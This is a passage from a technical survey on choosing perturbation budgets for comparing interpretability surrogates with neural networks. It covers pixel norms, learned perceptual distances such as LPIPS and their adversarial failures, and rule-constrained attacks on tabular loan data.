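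That is harmless if the surrogate only has to predict the network's outputs on photographs. But people often build a linear surrogate to read its weights, and each weight measures how the output changes when one pixel changes and the others stay the same. Averaged over all pixels, only 30/3,072 of the squared length of such a change lies along the data manifold. A claim that a certain pixel raises the score for "cat" is therefore almost entirely about images off the manifold, so a researcher who makes it cannot dismiss disagreements between the surrogate and the network on those images as unrealistic.

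Security is another reason, since an attacker can submit an image that no camera would take. The attacker also doesn't need full control over every pixel. Fawzi and colleagues restricted their perturbations to faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, which left fewer than one in 200 of the possible directions. They still changed a network's answer with an alteration that is invisible in the published picture.

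Some disagreements between the surrogate and the network can still matter more than others. In the linear example, the two have a gap of 0.5 at fewer than one in 10¹⁷⁹ points of the ball, and a surrogate with that fault may still predict the network's behavior on photographs very well.

To find out which kind of disagreement they have, researchers can add fresh random noise to the input the search returned and check whether the two models still differ. They can also split the perturbation as Stutz and colleagues did, remove the part that leads off the data, and run both models again. If the disagreement remains, it involves variation found in real images; otherwise it depended on the noise, at least as far as 50 neighbours can describe the data around one image. That description is rough for CIFAR-10, because even the nearest neighbour is usually many times farther away than the edge of the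 ball.

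## Replacing the pixel norm with a learned perceptual distance

Researchers have no formula for the distance to the data manifold, so they more often fix the norm ball by changing how it measures distance. They still compare each image with a single photograph, but they measure the change roughly as a person would see it instead of pixel by pixel.

Sharif and colleagues found that SSIM, an obvious candidate, can rate images of different subjects as more similar than images of the same subject. Two pictures of different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, and two portraits with different people's faces had 0.95. Adding noise to the originals left the subjects unchanged but gave lower values of 0.77 and 0.87. A picture of a horse and a slightly shifted copy had an SSIM of only 0.36. Any threshold low enough to accept the shifted horse would therefore also accept the wrong animal and the wrong face.

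Combining SSIM with a pixel norm does not necessarily help. If an image has to meet both a pixel budget and an SSIM threshold, the search still misses the moved horse. If it only has to meet one of them, the search can still return the wrong face.

### How LPIPS compares two images

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each image. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, found that such comparisons match human judgements of similarity much better than SSIM and other hand-designed measures do. The calculation has four steps:

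1. Run both images through an image classifier and record the activations of several layers. At each position in a layer, these form a list of numbers, one per filter.
2. Scale every list to length 1.
3. At each position, subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each difference by a weight for that filter, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

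Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, write this as

d(x, y) = Σₗ (1/HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ˡᵢⱼ − ŷˡᵢⱼ)‖²,

where x̂ˡᵢⱼ is the scaled list for image x at position (i, j) of layer l, Hₗ and Wₗ are the layer's height and width, wₗ contains the weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

Suppose a layer has two filters and a single position, and both weights are 1. If the activations are (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other, scaling them to unit length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the second image's activations are (6, 8) instead, they also scale to (0.6, 0.8), and the distance is zero. LPIPS therefore depends on the proportions between filter activations, not on their overall strength.

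Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights to choices made by people who saw a small reference picture and two distorted versions of it, and picked the version closer to the reference. Kettunen and colleagues report that LPIPS predicts such choices with 69 to 70 percent accuracy, compared with 63 percent for SSIM or the L2 norm and 73.9 percent for people predicting one another. The choices only rank two distortions of the same picture, so they don't show at what distance a change becomes visible or whether a picture looks real.

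### Searching within a perceptual budget

*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) uses LPIPS to define a budget that lets a search return any image z with d(x, z) ≤ ε. It leaves out the fitted weights and takes the square root of the sum, so its numbers are not directly comparable with those in papers that use the standard formula. Most of its tests calculate the distance with AlexNet, an early image classifier. This distance cannot exceed about 3.2, because the paper uses five layers and two unit vectors with no negative entries are at most √2 apart. The usual budget for testing is 0.5.

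A perceptual ball has an irregular shape, so a search cannot stay inside it simply by cutting each pixel change to a fixed range. Their strongest method, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), uses a penalty instead. They designed it to maximise the error of one network, but researchers could use it to maximise the disagreement D between a network f and a surrogate g:

maximise D(f(z), g(z)) − λ · max(0, d(x, z) − ε).

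The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows with the distance outside it. The search would then run as follows:

1. Start from the photograph with a little noise added, and set λ to 0.01.
2. Climb the gradient of the whole expression. Choose each step's length by its effect on LPIPS, not on the pixels.
3. If the image ends up outside the ball, multiply λ by 10. Repeat the climb for five rounds in all.
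4. If the final image is still outside, pull it back in.

The way a search returns the image to the ball can change the result considerably. A related method, perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD), moves the image back into the ball after every step. With the same ball, one robust network's accuracy was 45.2 percent when PPGD moved the image straight towards the original, and 28.7 percent when it followed the gradient of the distance.

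Laidlaw and colleagues also trained networks on images found within a perceptual budget. They then tested them on kinds of change not used in training: L-infinity and L2 perturbations, small spatial warps, recolouring and, only for ImageNet-100 (a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes), changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression works with. In the table, an image counts towards a network's score only if the network withstands every kind of attack on it.

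| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, four attacks | ImageNet-100, unaltered | ImageNet-100, five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 1.0% | 81.7% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 4.0% | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual, network's own activations | 82.4% | 21.9% | 72.6% | 32.5% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet's activations | 71.6% | 27.8% | 75.7% | 25.5% |

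Training with a single perceptual budget gave some protection against warps and recolouring, which pixel budgets hardly cover. Training for one norm still worked better against that norm. On ImageNet-100, the network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 55.7 percent accuracy under L-infinity attack, compared with 46.8 percent for the better of the two perceptual networks.

Perceptual training did not make the networks stable inside the perceptual ball. At a budget of 0.5, LPA reduced even the most resistant network to 9.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 percent on ImageNet-100. If a network's answer changes somewhere in nearly every ball, a search would probably find a disagreement for any surrogate that is not almost identical to the network. Finding one would then be weak evidence of how good the surrogate is.

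It is also unclear whether the LPIPS ball contains the other kinds of change. Laidlaw and colleagues show that nearly all photographs vulnerable to L2 or spatial attacks are also vulnerable to LPA, but each attack may fool the network with a different altered version of the same photograph. On CIFAR-10, the four other attacks produced images at an average LPIPS distance of 1.13, more than twice the budget used for testing.

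### What people noticed

To check whether LPIPS tracks what people see, the researchers showed participants an ImageNet-100 photograph and an altered version for one second each, with a quarter-second blank in between, and asked whether the two were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. When the two pictures were identical, people called them different 4.1 percent of the time.

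| Attack | Budget | Pairs that people called different |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 4/255 | 11% |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 39% |
| L2 | 4.7 | 12% |
| L2 | 9.4 | 51% |
| PPGD | LPIPS 0.5 | 9% |
| PPGD | LPIPS 1 | 25% |
| LPA | LPIPS 0.5 | 27% |
| LPA | LPIPS 1 | 45% |

Across all the attacks and budgets, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different, which is strong evidence that LPIPS ranks kinds of perturbation sensibly. But the correlation is between averages over many images, while a disagreement search returns one image at a time. In the last four rows, people also noticed LPA's changes more often than PPGD's at the same budget, and three times as often at 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA's images as imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with people noticing the changes in 27 percent of pairs.

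### Failures in both directions

LPIPS uses a neural network, so small perturbations can mislead it as they do other networks. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for perturbations that maximize LPIPS within an L-infinity budget of 0.05. For nearly all ImageNet-100 validation images, they raised the LPIPS distance between the original and perturbed versions above 0.5, which they take from Laidlaw and colleagues as the point where people can see a difference.

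They call a change of 0.05 nearly imperceptible, but it equals 12.75/255, and Laidlaw's participants noticed smaller changes, of 8/255, in 39 percent of pairs. Some of these large LPIPS values may therefore reflect visible differences.

Kettunen and colleagues provide clearer evidence. They altered 30 photographs to maximise their LPIPS distance from the originals, while keeping the L2 change no larger than that of slight noise. Although the photographs were nearly unchanged, this distance rose to 3.12 times the average distance between different photographs in the collection with one underlying network, and to 1.74 times with another.

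In the reverse experiment, they held LPIPS at the value that slight noise produces and moved each photograph towards a completely different picture. The resulting images were on average 15 to 16 times as far from the originals in L2 distance as the noisy versions were, and the published examples look nothing like their originals. They judged resemblance by eye and did not test it with participants.

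The first failure makes a disagreement search miss realistic inputs, and the second lets it return badly distorted pictures that meet the budget.

The shape of the ball helps explain why a search would find such pictures. For a small change v, LPIPS is roughly ½vᵀHv, where the matrix H describes its sensitivity in each direction. On images of 64 × 64 pixels, Kettunen and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of H was on average 112 million times the smallest. LPIPS grows with the square of the change's length, so if the approximation holds, a change in the least sensitive direction can be about 10,000 times as long as one in the most sensitive direction and have the same LPIPS value. The L2 norm weights all directions equally. A search that maximises disagreement will tend to use the insensitive directions, because they allow the most change in the pixels for a given LPIPS budget.

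Other perceptual measures have the same weakness. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, selected 12,227 cases in which every participant had picked the same distorted picture as closer to the reference. They then altered that picture imperceptibly until a metric ranked it as farther away. Every metric they tested, hand-designed or learned, was vulnerable. Perturbations computed against LPIPS also caused other metrics to rank the pictures wrongly, so checking the result of an LPIPS search with a second metric gives only partial protection.

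### Attempts to repair the distance

Kettunen and colleagues' remedy, E-LPIPS, averages LPIPS over many random transformations, such as shifts, flips, colour swaps and changes of scale, applying the same transformation to both images each time. It also changes the underlying network in several ways. When they repeated the attack towards a different picture, the image moved only 3 times as far as slight noise, instead of 15 to 16 times. The opposite attack raised the distance to 0.63 times the average between different photographs, much better than 3.12 times but still large for so small a change. Accuracy in predicting human choices stayed at 69 percent. The researchers do not claim that E-LPIPS is guaranteed to withstand stronger attacks.

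Ghazanfari and colleagues instead refitted the LPIPS weights on attacked images and left the network unchanged. On one group of distortions, their metric, R-LPIPS, predicted human choices with 75.2 percent accuracy under an L-infinity attack of 8/255, compared with 70.0 percent for LPIPS. They also used R-LPIPS as the budget for LPA, again set at 0.5. The accuracy of the more resistant CIFAR-10 network fell from 9.8 to 0.2 percent, and they present this as a stronger attack. However, R-LPIPS gives much smaller values than LPIPS for the same perturbation, so a budget of 0.5 probably allows larger changes. They say the changes are invisible but report no user study.

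Only a proof can rule out stronger attacks. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, first showed that DreamSim, a later metric that combines three large image networks, fails too: a perturbed copy that looked identical to the original could be as far from it as a picture of something else. They then built a metric with a provable limit on how much a perturbation δ can change the distance between images x and y:

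|d(x + δ, y) − d(x, y)| ≤ ‖δ‖₂.

The inequality prevents small changes from producing very large distances, but it does not prevent large changes from producing very small ones. Even a metric that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would satisfy it. The inequality is also useful only for tiny perturbations. This distance is 1 minus a cosine similarity, so it never exceeds 2, and the inequality adds no constraint once ‖δ‖₂ reaches 2, about a sixth of the largest L2 norm that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 permits on a 224 × 224 image.

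The best results so far come from robustly trained networks. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, retrained CLIP so that its output for a perturbed image stays close to the original CLIP's output for the clean one. On NIGHTS, a newer collection of human similarity judgments, one version's accuracy rose from 85.1 to 91.1 percent on clean images and from zero to 71.8 percent under an L-infinity attack of 4/255. On the older data used to fit LPIPS, its accuracy under attack was only 20.3 percent.

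They also tested directly for the more dangerous failure, in which very different images count as close. They started from a plain grey picture and changed it to increase its similarity to a given photograph. The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP, but showed the content of the photograph with the retrained network. Researchers who plan to use a perceptual budget can run the same test on their own metric to see what kinds of images its ball contains.

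These repairs bring back the pixel norm. R-LPIPS and the robust CLIP models are trained on perturbations inside pixel-norm balls, and LipSim's guarantee uses the L2 norm. Each assumes that a small enough pixel change should make little difference, so it still depends on the radius that a perceptual distance was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Comparing a perturbation with everyday changes

LPIPS may be more useful as a measurement after a search than as a limit during it, because a search that never uses LPIPS does not favor changes that LPIPS fails to detect. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer questions about images, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and then used LPIPS to compare the perturbations with two harmless operations.

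| Change to the image | Mean LPIPS | Mean SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Saving as a near-lossless JPEG | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping by two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

The attack changed the images about 11 times as much as saving them as JPEGs did, and slightly less than the crop did, as measured by LPIPS. It changed them much less than the crop did when measured by SSIM, which is consistent with the low value for the moved horse. The comparison shows the scale better than "0.067" alone, particularly since other papers calculate LPIPS differently.

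However, the largest LPIPS value for any attacked image was 0.385, more than five times the average for the crop. Khanmohammadi and colleagues do not claim that the change is invisible, and they say that close inspection reveals it in a minority of images. A similar LPIPS value also does not mean that an attacked image is as likely to occur as a cropped one.

In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) are similarly cautious. They studied attacks with an L1 budget, which limits the total size of the changes but lets an attacker concentrate them on a few pixels. When they also capped each change at 4/255, one attack on an ImageNet network succeeded 85 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent without the cap. The cap reduced the attack's median LPIPS by 68 percent and its median DISTS, another learned distance, by 62 percent. They conclude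 that the capped changes are smaller by these measures, but do not claim that people cannot see them.

### Perceptual distances in local surrogates

Perceptual distances can also help to build surrogates. Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021), in *Explainers in the Wild*, studied local surrogates that explain a prediction by the parts of the image that support it. The standard method divides a photograph into patches, blanks out random sets of patches to make 1,000 new images, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs on them. Each new image z has the weight

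π(x, z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

so that images close to the original x count most, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. The usual D depends only on how many patches are blank, so removing a patch of empty sky counts as much as removing a patch of the face.

Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez tried two perceptual distances in place of D, neither of them LPIPS. One is a multi-scale version of SSIM, and the other compares images after adjusting for local contrast. They paired 70 ImageNet photographs with copies distorted by blur, noise, fog and other effects, and kept only the pairs for which the network gave both images the same top two classes. With the usual D, the explanations for a photograph and its distorted copy differed by 1,181 on average, on a scale based on squared differences. With the perceptual distances, the averages were 739 and 756. The standard deviations were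 large, from 704 to 1,012.

Attacks on perceptual metrics are less of a concern here, because the distance only sets the weights of randomly generated images and nothing is optimized against it. But the study measures whether explanations stay the same, not whether the surrogates match the network, so a surrogate that gave every image the same explanation would get a perfect score. Part of the improvement could also come from fitting the surrogates with ridge regression, which shrinks their coefficients towards zero. It shrinks them more when the images have less total weight, and smaller coefficients differ less. Measuring each surrogate's fidelity to the network on both versions of the photograph would help to settle this.

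### One network judging the inputs of another

A perceptual budget lets one network determine which inputs researchers use to test another. In the extreme case the two are the same network, which Laidlaw and colleagues call a self-bounded attack, and the network's own errors determine which inputs the search can reach. If the network ignores stripes and therefore confuses zebras with horses, removing a zebra's stripes hardly changes its activations, so the altered picture is within the budget although people see a different animal. If the network overreacts to faint noise, a picture that people cannot tell from the original may be outside the budget.

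This is a particular problem for testing circuits. A limit on changes in the network's activations also limits how much the components outside the circuit can respond, because they are still part of the network. The circuit and the network are then more likely to agree, even if the circuit is a poor account of the network.

Using a separate network such as AlexNet avoids the most direct form of this circularity, but both networks may be insensitive to the same changes. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) notes that LPIPS can get worse as the underlying classifier gets better, and proposes a measure without deep features. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even an untrained network gave distances closer to human perception than the L2 norm did, so some of LPIPS's success does not depend on what a classifier has learned. Human similarity judgments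 provide an outside check, but people made them for particular kinds of distortion, and an adversarial search can produce images unlike any of those.

A distance that matched human vision perfectly would remove the circularity, but it would still measure how close an image is to one photograph, not how likely the image is. A ball that excluded every visible change would, like a small norm ball, contain invisible patterns that cameras almost never produce and leave out new photographs of the same subject.

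## Records close to a real loan application that could not exist

The monthly payment in a loan application has to follow from the amount, the interest rate and the term, so researchers can use this rule to identify some records in a norm ball that could not exist. This is an advantage over images, since nobody can write down a rule that separates photographs from static. Local surrogates are also common for tables, the usual form of data in banks and hospitals.

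### Fitting a surrogate around one record

The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) describes the version for tables. It works much like the patch-based explanations of photographs in the previous section, but makes new records x′ by randomly changing the values in a record x. New records farther from x again get less weight, for instance exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ²).

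The width σ acts as a budget without a sharp cutoff. A record at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, one at 2σ has 0.018 and one at 3σ has 0.0001. With a norm ball, every record inside would have a weight of 1 and every record outside a weight of 0.

With many columns, this neighbourhood can be much wider than "local" suggests. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) notes that LIME draws its samples from a normal distribution around x and sets the default width by a rule of thumb based on the number of columns. Suppose there are 28 columns, the samples vary by one standard deviation in each, and σ² is 28. After weighting, their spread is still 1/√(1 + 2/28) = 0.97 standard deviations per column, about as wide as the whole data set. If σ is 1 instead, a typical sample has a weight of e⁻²⁸, and a handful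 of the nearest samples determine the fit.

Other methods sample elsewhere, which changes what the surrogate describes:

| Method | Where the samples lie | What the surrogate describes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Around the record, in every column | The network near this applicant |
| GSLS | In a ball around the nearest point with a different prediction | The nearest part of the boundary between approval and rejection |
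| LEAP | Around the record, in the few directions in which nearby data vary | The network along the data |
| PALEX | At copies of the record with some values taken from real data | The effect of other applicants' values |
| KernelSHAP | At copies with some values fixed and the rest averaged out | Each column's share of the prediction |

A rejected applicant may want to know what separates them from similar people who got a loan, while a regulator may be looking for discrimination, so one surrogate model is unlikely to serve both. For one person in the Adult data set of census records, LIME and KernelSHAP gave conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

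### A loan that does not add up

LIME changes each column separately, which can produce a loan that no bank could issue. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, give the equation that links four columns in data from the lender Lending Club:

I = L · R(1 + R)ᵀ / ((1 + R)ᵀ − 1),

where L is the amount, R the monthly interest rate, T the number of months and I the monthly payment. For 10,000 dollars over 36 months at 12 percent a year, R is 0.01 and the payment is 332.14 dollars. Now change every column by 1 percent:

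| Column | Real record | Altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| Annual rate | 12% | 12.12% |
| Term in months | 36 | 36.36 |
| Monthly payment | 332.14 | 328.82 |

The altered amount, rate and term require a payment of $333.28, so the payment in the record is off by $4.46. With the term restored to 36 months, the payment should be $336.04.

The amount, rate and term determine the payment, so valid records form a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. The surface has no volume in that space, so a random point in the ball is invalid with probability one, however small the ball is. Rounding to the nearest cent gives the surface a little thickness, but a range of 1 percent either side of 332.14 contains about 664 payments in cents, and at most one of them is right for a given amount, rate and term. The surface corresponds to the data manifold for images,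 except that here we know its formula.

The equation also illustrates the earlier point that real data may not determine a surrogate's weights. Near this loan, the payment rises by 0.033 dollars for each dollar borrowed and by 4.8 dollars for each percentage point of annual interest, and falls by about 7.5 dollars for each extra month. Suppose the network lowers its score by 0.01 for each dollar of payment and ignores the other columns. One surrogate does the same, while another ignores the payment and uses the equivalent weights on amount, rate and term. The two give almost identical scores on real loans close to this one. LIME can distinguish them only with samples in which the payment does not follow from the amount, rate and term.

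Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure a surrogate's fidelity on randomly perturbed copies of the original record. If the perturbations ignore the payment equation, a surrogate can get a high fidelity score for matching the network on loans that could not exist.

### Whole numbers, categories and units

Lenders also count in whole months, so a term of 36.36 months is impossible. If a lender offers only 36- and 60-month terms, the smallest valid change is 24 months.

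A perturbation budget can also allow impossible values in categorical fields. Researchers usually give each option its own column, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest (one-hot encoding). Changing a loan's purpose from "car" to "wedding" changes two columns by 1, an L2 distance of 1.41. An L2 budget of 0.5 excludes this ordinary change but allows a purpose of 0.7 "car" and 0.3 "wedding", which is 0.42 away and could not appear in a real application.

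The size of the change a budget allows also depends on how researchers scale the columns. If they scale each column to run from 0 to 1, and loan amounts in the data range from $1,000 to $41,000, a change of 0.1 is $4,000. Adding a single loan of $401,000 to the data raises that to $40,000. Dividing by the standard deviation instead makes the budget less sensitive to one unusual loan, but a change of 0.1 is then a tenth of a standard deviation rather than a tenth of the range. This problem doesn't arise with pixels because they all share one scale.

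### Searching with and without the rules

Simonetto and colleagues wrote down the rules for four data sets and turned each rule into a penalty that is zero when a record obeys the rule. The penalty is |a − b| for an equation a = b and max(0, a − b) for an inequality a ≤ b. For the altered loan, the payment equation gives a penalty of 4.46 before any rescaling.

They then attacked two neural networks, one that judges loan applications and one that detects traffic from botnets (groups of hijacked computers). With every column scaled from 0 to 1, they attacked 4,000 loan records with an L2 budget of 0.2 and 389 botnet records with an L2 budget of 4. The table shows how often each method fooled the network with any record, and how often it did so with a valid one.

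| Method | Loans, any record | Loans, valid record | Botnet, any record | Botnet, valid record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient search | 22.2% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain search, then a solver to repair the record | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient search with penalties | 22.0% | 9.9% | 17.6% | 0% |
| Genetic search | 99.9% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |

The plain search found no valid records. Repairing its results did not help, because either the repaired records no longer fooled the network or the solver found no valid record within the budget. The genetic search starts with copies of the real record, mixes and mutates them, and keeps those that best combine fooling the network, staying close to the original and satisfying the rules.

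If researchers count every disagreement that a plain search finds between a surrogate and the network, they may reject the surrogate because of impossible loans. If they discard the impossible loans and have none left, they may wrongly conclude that the two agree on valid loans. The plain search found no valid way to fool the loan network, although one existed within the budget for at least 97.5 percent of the loans. The genetic search also needs no gradients, so it suits surrogates such as decision trees.

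The type of rule also affects how often an attack produces valid records by chance. For web addresses, the rules are inequalities and if-then conditions. For example, the host name cannot be longer than the whole address. The values that satisfy an inequality fill a region with volume, so a search can land there by chance. An attack that did not enforce the rules fooled a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) on 11.3 percent of the addresses, and did so with a valid record on 8.5 percent of them. On loans, the same attack succeeded 11.9 percent of the time, but never with a valid record.

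Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, build the rules into the search region:

‖d‖ ≤ ε and x + d satisfies every rule.

After each gradient step, their method recalculates any column that an equation determines, such as the payment. This can push the record out of the ball, so they check the distance again at the end. If the gradient search fails, they run the genetic search. Recalculating at each step made a clear difference only on the loans, where one network, TabNet, kept 6.3 percent accuracy under the gradient search with recalculation and 30.4 percent without it.

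The same three researchers compared attacks with and without rules in *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark covering loans, botnets, malware, phishing and intensive care. They count an invalid record as a failed attack. The table gives the accuracy of five networks on loans that should be rejected, with an L2 budget of 0.5.

| Network | Unaltered loans | Attack without rules | Attack with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
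| TabTransformer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 7.9% |
| RLN | 68.3% | 68.3% | 0.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| VIME | 67.0% | 67.0% | 2.4% |
| STG | 66.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |

Judged by the attack without rules, STG is the weakest of the five. With the rules enforced, it is by far the strongest.

Even the search with rules gives only a lower bound on the number of failures. When Simonetto and colleagues raised the budget from 0.25 to 1, TabTransformer's accuracy on the loans fell from 23.8 to 2.2 percent, but at a budget of 5 it rose to 7.1 percent. The larger ball contains the smaller ones, so the search must have been less successful at the largest budget.

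Later work has adopted the approach. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) defines an attack as the smallest L2 change that fools a classifier and obeys the rules. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) applies the combined gradient and genetic search to large pretrained models for tables.

### Do norms track what looks normal in a table?

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, tested five attacks on three kinds of model and five public data sets. Besides L-p distances, they measured how many columns changed, how large the changes were relative to each column's spread, and how far they departed from the pattern of the data. For the last they used the Mahalanobis distance,

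√(d V⁻¹ dᵀ),

where V is the covariance matrix, which records how the columns vary together. Suppose two columns each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03, while raising one and lowering the other gives 4.47. The L2 distance is 1.41 in both cases.

On breast cancer records, a one-step attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 produced average L2 distances of 1.53 against logistic regression and 1.42 against a neural network. The reported Mahalanobis distances differed much more, at 0.71 and 0.28.

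These values may be wrong. If the 30 columns run from 0 to 1, as the budget suggests, each has a variance of at most 0.25, and a change of L2 length 1.42 cannot have a Mahalanobis distance below 0.52. The calculation may have used V instead of its inverse, in which case a high value would mean that the change follows the data's main pattern. Either way, the two changes had similar L2 lengths but related very differently to that pattern.

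An attack that looks for the smallest L2 change can produce an impossible record. In COMPAS, a data set of criminal defendants used to predict whether they will reoffend, one such attack changed a defendant's age from 80 to 18 but left the age category at "Greater than 45".

The study had no human raters. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues say that nobody has tested the proposed measures of imperceptibility for tables against human judgement, and they use L2 because it is well established. *TabAttackBench* (2025) scores attacks on four of the properties that He and colleagues use, but consistency between related columns is not one of the four.

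### Valid but unlikely

Even a search confined to valid records may return one that is very unlikely to occur. In another COMPAS case, the attack turned an 83-year-old with no prior offences into an 18-year-old with 38. This time the age category changed to "Less than 25" to match the new age, but hardly any 18-year-old has 38 prior offences.

Rules also cover only what someone thought to write down. The 2021 loan data have 47 columns after encoding, and Simonetto and colleagues found ten rules that link columns. They also kept each column between its lowest and highest values in the training data, but a record can reach several of these extremes at once. For example, a very large loan to someone with a very low income can still have a correctly calculated payment. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) notes that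 attacks handle different kinds of rules, so their results range from loosely to fully realistic.

Some rules about which columns may change are too strict for comparing a surrogate with a network. Simonetto et al. keep 19 loan columns fixed because the lender controls them and an attacker cannot change them. He et al. object to attacks that change a person's race or sex. But real applicants differ in all of these columns, and a regulator checking for discrimination needs a surrogate that responds to race exactly as the network does. A search for disagreements should therefore be able to change these columns, as long as the whole record remains possible.

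To judge how likely a valid record is, researchers would need to know how often its combination of values occurs among real applicants, which they can't learn from the payment equation.
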